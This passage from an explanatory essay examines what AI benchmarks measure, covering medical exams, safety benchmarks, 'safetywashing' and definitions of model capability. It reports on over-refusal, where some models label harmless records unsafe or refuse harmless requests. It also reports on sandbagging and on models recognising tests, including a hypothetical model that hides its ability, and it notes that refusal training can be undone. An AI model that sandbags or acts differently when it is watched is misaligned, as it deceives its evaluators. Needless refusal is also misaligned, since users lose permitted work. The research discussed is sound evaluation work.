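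The poor predictions show that lives are inherently unpredictable only if the teams had enough data and the survey recorded the right things. The survey covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about each. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found influences it had missed, such as the support one successful girl had from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor.

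### From exam questions to patients

The medical developer's conclusion needs several steps, and each adds assumptions to those before it:

| Step | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would get about 90% of similar questions right | The questions are new to the model, come independently from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other medical tests | Scores hold up when the format, the source of the questions or the metric changes |
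| Conceptualization | It can diagnose patients | The questions capture what matters in diagnosis and cover the range of cases, and the marking reflects good diagnosis |
| Decision | A clinic should use it | The rule for using it weighs benefits and harms properly, is fair to different groups, and does no wider damage |

Generalization is the easiest step. For a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of $1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or about two percentage points, so the model should get between 88% and 92% of similar questions right. That margin accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, not for contamination.

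Extrapolation is already shakier. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that removing the answer options from medical questions cut models' scores by 10 to 26 points, which would lower a score of 90% to between 64% and 80%. Lucky guesses explain little of this. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, then $k + (1-k)/4 = 0.9$, so $k$ is about 0.87 and guessing adds only about three points. *MedRoundsQA* attributes most of the loss to models ruling out wrong options and matching patterns. Doctors also rule out alternatives, but they are not given four options that are certain to include the right diagnosis.

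Conceptualization requires the exam to resemble diagnosis. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) points out that written exams leave out taking a patient's history, physically examining the patient and deciding with incomplete information. The question writer has usually done part of this work already by picking out the relevant findings.

*MedRoundsQA* tested history-taking by letting models question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. On 60 difficult cases, resident physicians using the same interface reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, nearly twice the models' rate. One model typically stopped after five turns and was right 25% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier study of 2,400 real cases, in which accurate diagnosis did not guarantee good performance on a doctor's other decisions. Newer models may well question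 patients better, but we could not learn that from a multiple-choice score.

The decision step depends on the people who will use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. On their own, three language models named relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than a control group free to use any source. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the experiment tested people using a chatbot, as they would if a health service offered one. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures.

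An average can also hide unfairness. If 100 of the 1,000 questions are about children, a model could get 45% of those right and 95% of the others, and still score 90% overall. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the 45% would be about ten points. Someone deciding whether to use the model in a children's hospital would need a different test.

### When the ability is hidden

We can watch a model try to diagnose a patient, but developers also claim less visible abilities, such as clinical reasoning or a "theory of mind" (an understanding of what other people believe and want). For these, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two conditions. There must be a plausible theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test must sample the behaviour that the theory connects with the ability.

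A theory of an ability helps because it predicts more than a high score. If clinical reasoning means combining the evidence in a case, then removing important evidence should usually make the answers worse. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) ran a similar test on Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, using open models small enough to run on a single workstation. Withholding the clinical image, or swapping it for another, left accuracy unchanged. The text alone may have been enough to answer the questions, in which case correct answers are not evidence that the models can read medical images. In between 13% and 38% of the correct answers, the model rejected a wrong option for a clinically unsound reason.

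Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that their conditions are hard to meet. Psychologists have worked on theories of human thought for decades, but nobody knows whether language models work enough like human minds for those theories to apply. A theory may matter more for benchmarks than it did for thermometers, which people made and used long before they understood heat. Thermometer makers could check their instruments against one another and against the freezing point of water, while benchmark makers can compare their tests with one another but have no fixed points to check them against.

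### What a test leaves out and lets in

Psychologists distinguish two ways a test can fail to measure the intended ability, or construct. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test leaves out part of the ability, as a medical exam does if candidates never have to question a patient. *Construct irrelevance* means something outside the ability affects the score. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. For instance, if examiners add long typed interviews to test history-taking, typing speed may start to affect scores.

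Irrelevant influences can lower a score as well as raise it. For example, a test that requires free-text answers to match the key exactly will mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared some of its model rankings with those from an earlier study, HELM. The average correlation was only 0.25 on four benchmarks of this kind, compared with 0.74 on the other ten, probably because the two studies had led models to format their answers differently.

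Sometimes the scoring rule itself is at fault. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

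Precision is the share of records labelled unsafe by a system that are in fact unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the system labels unsafe. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

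Wang and colleagues also used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks, and rated a model as safer the less of each task it completed. A model could therefore score well by refusing or by trying and failing. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, but it is small and may have lacked the skill for some of the tasks. On R-Judge, the same model labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

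### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Comparing tests can reveal problems that are hard to see in any one of them. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two kinds of evidence to look for. Tests of the same construct should agree (*convergent* evidence), and tests of different constructs should agree less (*discriminant* evidence). If a new test of honesty ranks people almost exactly as an arithmetic test does, it may not be measuring honesty.

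Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for discriminant evidence in AI safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general capability, such as MMLU. They then calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most from model to model, and used it as each model's capability score. This single number captured 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

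$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Like Kendall's tau, $\rho$ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The simple formula assumes that no models tie. These are some of the results, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means safer:

| Benchmark | What it is for | Correlation with capability |
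|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

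Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On MMLU, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another common measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had one of only 0.20. The Brier score includes an extra term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so accurate models look better calibrated.

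A safety benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still measure safety. Children's heights and vocabularies both increase with age, but a tape measure still measures height. More capable models may also be more truthful. The correlation only undermines the claim that a higher score reflects work specifically on safety. The models in the study also ranged from very small to some of the best open ones of their time, and such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation is not a sign of quality either. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

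Later studies suggest that the problem goes beyond safety. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or nearly identical scores. Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. This gives little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities in language models. Psychologists use the term *jangle fallacy* for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

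Safety benchmarks often had the opposite problem, the *jingle fallacy*, in which one name covers different things. Scores on many pairs of benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not blame the tests for this. Benchmark makers seldom define what they are measuring, so the researchers grouped the tests under broad labels themselves, and a label like "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies.

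They did find one clear case of a misleading name. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and companies releasing new models often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

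Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge also tended to agree with one another, and sharing this scoring method predicted agreement better than sharing a subject. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general capability, which may account for some of the overlap between benchmarks. Their main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether safety is a single trait. They analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless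 ones, so these two effects would partly cancel out in an average over all eight benchmarks.

All of this evidence consists of correlations across models, and these are unreliable when there are few models. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the selections gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

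### Can a dataset stand for general ability?

"Language understanding" is a broader term than "bias", so it probably covers even more unrelated tendencies. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no dataset can measure an ability so general. They compare the attempt to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are an odd assortment, including one just for carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

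Raji and colleagues think the contents of well-known benchmarks are arbitrary. The makers of GLUE, a set of language tasks, informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They chose among them mainly for practical reasons, such as licences and file formats, without a theory of which skills language understanding requires. ImageNet's makers wanted to cover the whole world of objects, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues do not think adding more material to a benchmark would help, since the knowledge of the world that people use to understand language has no natural limit.

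Nobody can draw a fair sample of the tasks that involve understanding language, because there is no list of them all and no agreement on how much each should count. This objection is much harder to answer than the objection that a dataset is finite, because a poll of a thousand people can represent a country when the pollster knows which population to sample.

Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, replies that this criticism applies to only one use of scores. Researchers who use a benchmark like MMLU to see whether they are improving don't need it to certify a system for use in the real world. A critic who shows that it cannot certify a system has therefore not shown that benchmarks are broken.

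This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon benchmarks, but Raji and colleagues recommend them for concrete, well-defined tasks. They also worry that famous datasets narrow a field's research. Koyejo does accept that benchmarks can steer research in the wrong direction.

### Guiding research and certifying readiness

Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, compares the two uses to a compass and a certificate. A compass only has to point in the right direction. ImageNet worked well as a compass, because models kept their ranking on new pictures even though their accuracy fell. A certificate has to show that a system is good enough for a particular use, so the level of the score matters. Since 1967, evaluators of social programmes have similarly distinguished *formative* evaluation, which helps to improve a programme, from *summative* evaluation, which judges whether it works. Koyejo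 thinks problems start when people use a number produced for one purpose to serve the other without new evidence.

Mistakes in the two uses also harm different people. A research team that follows a misleading score may waste a training run, but it chose to take that risk. If a misleading score puts an unsafe system on the market, it harms users who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a private trial first. Regulators often have to rely on public evidence or act after the harm, and developers will optimise for any threshold they set. Regulators therefore need stronger evidence than research teams or companies do, but have fewer ways to get it. Certificates of this kind exist for aircraft and medical devices, but not for general-purpose AI systems.

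Koyejo's distinction draws on interviews that he and others conducted in September 2024 for *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). They spoke to 19 people who worked in research, policy or product development, all of whom used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a better score was usually enough to call a new method an improvement. People in policy and product development wanted to know whether a model was good enough, and seldom thought a benchmark could show this. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. A researcher in medical AI said that multiple-choice results had not carried over well to clinical settings.

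A low score could end a project, but a high score rarely settled whether to release a model. This makes sense if the benchmark tests something necessary but not sufficient for the job. A model that fails a medical exam probably lacks knowledge that a doctor needs, unless the exam's format caused the failure. Passing removes that doubt, but the model could still lack other skills a doctor needs.

Speech recognition was an exception. Its usual metric, the share of words a system gets wrong, is very close to what users care about, so it takes far fewer assumptions to get from the score to a conclusion about what the system can do. The interviews are better evidence of how practitioners reason than of how common each view is, because all 19 participants were in the United States, most were men, and the researchers found some of them through other participants.

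### Tests built for people

Developers often report how models do on exams for doctors or lawyers, partly because readers already know what it means for a person to pass. But part of that meaning depends on facts about people. A medical student who knows how to treat heart failure has almost certainly also learned to talk to patients, because medical schools teach both, so examiners who test knowledge of treatment can take much of the skill with patients for granted. A language model may have learned the treatment from text without learning to talk to patients, as models' trouble with simulated patients suggests.

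Even for people, an exam is seldom the only requirement. The Spanish exam gives successful candidates a place in specialist training, where experienced doctors supervise them for years. A model that matches their scores has matched them only at the start of that training, and only on the abilities the exam tests.

The meaning of a test does not always change this much. If a model correctly answers a new question about a drug's dose, it has given the right dose, however it learned to do so. A human exam loses more of its meaning when given to a model if its examiners assume things about the test-taker that they do not test. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise against simply giving human tests to language models, but they want researchers to borrow the methods psychologists use to check such tests.

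Psychologists use one of those methods to check whether people from two groups who have the same overall ability do equally well on each question. Researchers could do the same with medical students and models that have the same total score. If the models failed mostly on questions that the students found easy, the equal totals would not mean equal medical knowledge.

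## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

A language model may add two numbers correctly with one prompt and fail with another, so even a well-designed test of addition leaves open whether the model can add. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their answer on an old idea in philosophy, that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On this view, a pianist can play the piano even while waiting at a bus stop with no piano.

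### Succeeding when it tries

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Roughly, in symbols:

$$\exists B \text{ such that, reliably across questions } q: \quad T_B(q) \rightarrow S_B(q)$$

Here $B$ is a set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt. $T_B(q)$ means that the model tries to do the task on question $q$ under those conditions, and $S_B(q)$ means that it succeeds.

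The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. If it had 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would produce any particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. It could in principle answer any question, but nobody would call that an ability.

The condition about trying excludes coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to reply "57" to any question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model did not need to add the numbers. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers use a simpler definition that requires only reliable success under some conditions. That definition would also credit a model with the ability if it had memorised every answer on the test.

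A model "tries" to add, in this sense, if addition best explains its output, whether or not the output is correct. The model need not have intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose checking this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that always replies "57" fails the first test, and one that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

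A model that multiplied the numbers would also pass both of these checks. To rule that out, we need a change that affects sums and products differently. Replacing 23 and 34 with 24 and 33 leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792. In general, we can test a rival explanation by finding an input for which it predicts a different output.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this doesn't always work. In translation, for example, it is hard to find a change to a sentence that shouldn't affect the answer. And no test of behaviour can distinguish two processes that always give the same output, so they think researchers will sometimes have to look inside the model.

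One way to evaluate a model is to ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and see how often the rest were correct. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95 of 100 requests for a phishing email and writes a convincing one in response to the other five. It succeeded on 5% of the requests, but on all of those it attempted. The refusals are not evidence that it can't write phishing emails, though five attempts are only weak evidence that it can do so reliably.

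Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it try less often without removing its ability to fulfill them. Such training changes the model's parameters relatively little, and people can often undo it with a little more training or get around it with a clever prompt. If the training worked perfectly, though, no prompt would make the model try. We would then probably say that it could not fulfill such requests, even if it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know this problem from human cases, and Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing it by requiring that the model have some real chance of producing an output that leads to success.

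### What counts as the model

A claim about what a model can do also depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which scores every possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, any hidden instructions from the developer, and tools such as a web search. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If researchers kept some part of the surrounding software the same in every test, it would make sense to count that part as belonging to the model.

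The boundary between a model and the product built around it matters when a company filters the model's replies. If the filter blocked every harmful reply, the product could not give harmful advice, but the model inside it still could. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division to describe evaluations, listing the model's identity separately from its settings, tools and token limits.

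Harding and Sharadin argue that giving two models the same prompt isn't necessarily a fair comparison, because a prompt that suits one model may hold the other back. They would look for the conditions in which each model does best, and exclude prompts that give away the answer by requiring that the model be trying to do the task. HELM, a large comparison of language models, deliberately used the same prompts for every model, on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin reply that what users can do with a model is a separate question from what the model can do.

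Another approach is to define a model's ability by averaging over natural rewordings of a question. *Position*, a 2025 paper on theories of capability, sets out several theories of this kind. It argues that researchers who assume different theories will get results they cannot compare, but it does not argue that any of the theories is correct. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly with its best prompt and 60% on average across ordinary wordings. A company that writes its own prompts can expect close to 95%, while a member of the public should expect 60%. A safety team should also care about the higher figure, because a determined attacker will search for the best prompt.

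### Training, luck and tools

Some models succeed only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as a new model because its parameters are different, so its success does not directly show what the original could do. But if very little training was enough, the original probably had the ability already. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computation required, though this measure has no obvious cut-off. A hundred examples that show a model how to format its answers probably teach it no mathematics, unlike the much larger set of problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used to prepare models for GSM8K.

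A model that finds correct proofs in one attempt out of a hundred is a harder case. If it always proves the same one theorem in a hundred, it has a narrow ability. If instead it has a 1% chance on each attempt at any theorem, it is unreliable, but it is also doing something that random guessing would almost never achieve. Its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{k}$$

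which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A model connected to a program that checks proofs can therefore find a proof quite reliably, given enough attempts. Without the checker, a user would have to pick out the correct proof from hundreds of wrong ones. How reliable a model must be also depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, we may be concerned if the model succeeds in any situation at all.

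Reliability can also vary with details that seem irrelevant to the task. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason before answering do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

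If a model can multiply large numbers only by running a Python program, it is natural to say that the model and Python together can multiply them. The model still has to write the right program and use the result. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of language models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until researchers added software that made them reason explicitly and verify their moves. The improved play is an ability of the whole system. Someone who plans to use the model without the software needs to know how much each part contributes, but someone who plans to use the whole system does not.

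### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists use a related distinction, which Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. *Competence* is the internal knowledge that explains an ability, and *performance* is what someone does when they use it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who understands nothing of a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

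A test score can overstate or understate ability, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or knows the subject but panics and fails. AI researchers have been much more alert to scores that overstate ability. For example, Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of causes and effects, so its high score there is poor evidence that it can reason about causes.

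Developmental psychologists have had to take the second possibility seriously. Babies drop their toys as though they had no idea what gravity will do, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers instead showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that the babies knew unsupported objects fall, and that a test that depended on their hands would have missed that knowledge.

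### Abilities that prompts can miss

Researchers can sometimes look for hidden knowledge in a language model in an unusual way, by reading the probabilities it assigns to words without asking it a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used this method to test six models, ranging from one with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3.5. One experiment used 735 pairs of sentences that differed in a point of grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They checked whether each model gave the correct sentence a higher probability, and also showed it both sentences and asked which was better English. Another experiment used 395 pairs in which only one ending was plausible, such as an archer releasing an arrow rather than an interview.

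Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. A model can assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences and still answer wrongly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, because answering also requires it to understand the instruction and report a judgement. In a smaller experiment in Mandarin, however, GPT-3.5 chose the correct sentence about 80% of the time when Hu and Levy asked it, compared with 60% when they read the probabilities, so either method can underestimate a model. Newer models may be better at answering such questions, but outsiders often cannot check because companies have restricted access to the probabilities.

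Comparisons between people and models can also be unequal. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

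What a model can do also depends on how much computation it uses. In another of Millière and Rathkopf's examples, an experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal processing, but with more steps it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", even though its parameters and the question were the same.

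The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, objected in 2023 that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He wrote that people may recover from a mistake if they have more time, but that more time doesn't help a model. That was a fair description of a model that had to answer at once. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, and these models often do better when they can write more.

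### Anthropocentric bias, and the danger of excuses

Critics of AI often warn against anthropomorphism, the mistake of seeing human qualities in a machine without good evidence. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers also make the opposite mistake, which they call *anthropocentric bias*. One form is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, without considering whether something else caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a model's success because the model works differently from a person. If a model has learned a general method of addition that differs from the one taught in schools, they would still say that it can add. They would not say this of a model that looks up memorised sums, because it could not handle new ones.

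The philosopher Cameron Buckner had earlier made a similar charge, using the term "anthropofabulation". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence, which arises because critics examine mach​ines' results much more sceptically than human ones.

If a failure can always be due to something other than a lack of ability, then no result can count against a model. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks an ability or failed for another reason. One group of researchers found that language models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" Another group repeated the test with the alphabet in a new order, and the models did much worse. The first group replied that the new version required models to count positions in the alphabet,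 which they did badly without a tool such as Python. People also have to keep count, but they can easily look back at the list of letters.

Millière and Rathkopf accept an excuse like this only if the extra demand lowers the model's performance and is independent of the ability in question. To determine whether the demand lowers performance, researchers can use the method in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which compares a model's unaided results with its results when given the correct answers to the earlier steps of a task. In the analogy test, they could give the model the position of every letter. If the model still failed, counting would not be a sufficient excuse.

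It is harder to say whether counting is independent of analogical reasoning, because that depends on what we mean by analogical reasoning. Someone could reasonably say that working out which letter comes next in an unfamiliar alphabet is exactly what the test should measure. So the distinction between performance and competence doesn't excuse every failure, and we can draw it only as clearly as we define the ability being tested.

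Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone points out that this was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

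### Models that recognise tests

People may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and so may language models. A model might give worse answers than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more safely than it would with real users. To do either in response to a test, the model must be able to tell the test from ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored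 higher than that company's older ones.

Recognising tests is itself an ability, so measuring it raises the same problems. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on one model and put them to all the others. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the records to search for the best questions for each model, then checked those questions on the rest. They found that a fixed set could underestimate a model's ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. They had to take their records of real use from public sources, which may not resemble what a company's models normally receive.

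Their experiment does not show that models act differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently, and that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Other studies have found larger effects, whose size and direction differ from model to model, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was safely aligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

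Sandbagging also exposes a weakness in Harding and Sharadin's check for trying. Suppose a model deliberately adds one to every sum. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so it seems to be trying to add and always failing. An evaluator who used only those two tests would conclude that it could not add. The constant error of one would reveal the sandbagging in this case, but a model that made more varied mistakes would be much harder to catch.

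### Showing that a model cannot

It is easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it cannot. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to establish an ability. Establishing an inability would require showing that the model fails under every set of conditions, and nobody can test them all. If a model fails 300 independent attempts with one prompt, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of success with that prompt is below 1%. This result puts no limit on its chance of success with a different prompt, more time to reason or a better tool.

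It is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can, because the evaluator has to anticipate methods that nobody has tried yet. To show that a model can do something, the evaluator still has to rule out luck, memorised answers and prompts that give the solution away, but these are a limited number of checks on results the evaluator already has.

A mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether a model can do something, but only for particular conditions. Millière and Rathkopf cite a proof that Transformers cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps if they have to answer immediately. The cited work also shows that they can solve more of these problems if they write out intermediate steps first.

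The difference matters most for dangerous abilities, where a developer wants to say that a model cannot, for example, help someone make a weapon. The developer can usually support only a narrower claim, that a team with certain skills, tools and computing power tried for a certain time to get the model to do it and failed. That may be enough to justify releasing the model if likely attackers have fewer resources than the team did. The developer will need to test the claim again when better prompts or tools appear, even if the model has not changed.

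## Can two systems score the same and work differently inside?

There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, if we count 23 + 34 and 34 + 23 separately. One program stores all the answers in a table and looks them up. Another adds the digits column by column and carries. Both score 100% on any test of two-digit addition, and both pass Harding and Sharadin's checks for whether a system is trying to add.

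The adding program can answer 123 + 456, but the table can't because it has no entry for that question. But someone can extend the table. Sums of two three-digit numbers need another 810,000 entries, and each further digit multiplies the number of new entries by 100, while the adding program can stay the same length. For any finite range of numbers, some table gives the right answer to every question in that range.

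Most people would say that only one of these programs adds. If they are right, whether a system adds depends on more than the answers it gives on a test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a far larger table to argue the same about intelligence.

### Repairing a definition

Block argued against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is just behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. He wanted to refute the best version of the view, so he spent much of his paper improving it.

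He started from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The crudest definition of intelligence equates it with passing this test. Under that definition the test cannot be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by luck or failed for some irrelevant reason. Defining intelligence as a *disposition*, or standing tendency, to pass avoids this problem, because a single result is then only evidence of the tendency.

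That definition still depends on the judges, who may be too hard on a machine with an unfamiliar style or too easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it replied with one of its stock questions about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judges from the definition. He let his opponents assume an objective standard for "sensible" replies, although he doubted anyone could supply one.

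Defining intelligence as a disposition also causes problems. Philosophers had pointed out that people can be in pain without any tendency to show it, because they are paralysed or determined to hide it. Likewise, an intelligent machine might be programmed to believe that it should act stupid. Block's last revision replaced the disposition with a *capacity*, which a system can have without using it. The opposite case seems impossible, because an unintelligent system would need intelligence to pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

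Under the final definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything someone might type. This definition is close to Harding and Sharadin's account of what a model can do.

### The machine that looks up every reply

Block then described a system that satisfies the definition. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers picks out every conversation in which the second speaker's lines are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the system finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second line, B. When the judge replies with C, the system finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is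 up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so by the definition it is intelligent. But it only matches strings of text, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Block calls this view *psychologism*.

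The argument depends on that verdict. Block rejects the objection that the same verdict would apply to every computer program, since programmers are always responsible for what their machines do. He argues that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours does not belong to the parents who brought us up. By contrast, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape.

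Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. He admits he cannot say exactly what richer processing intelligence needs, but he thinks he doesn't have to, since we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

### Intelligent Martians

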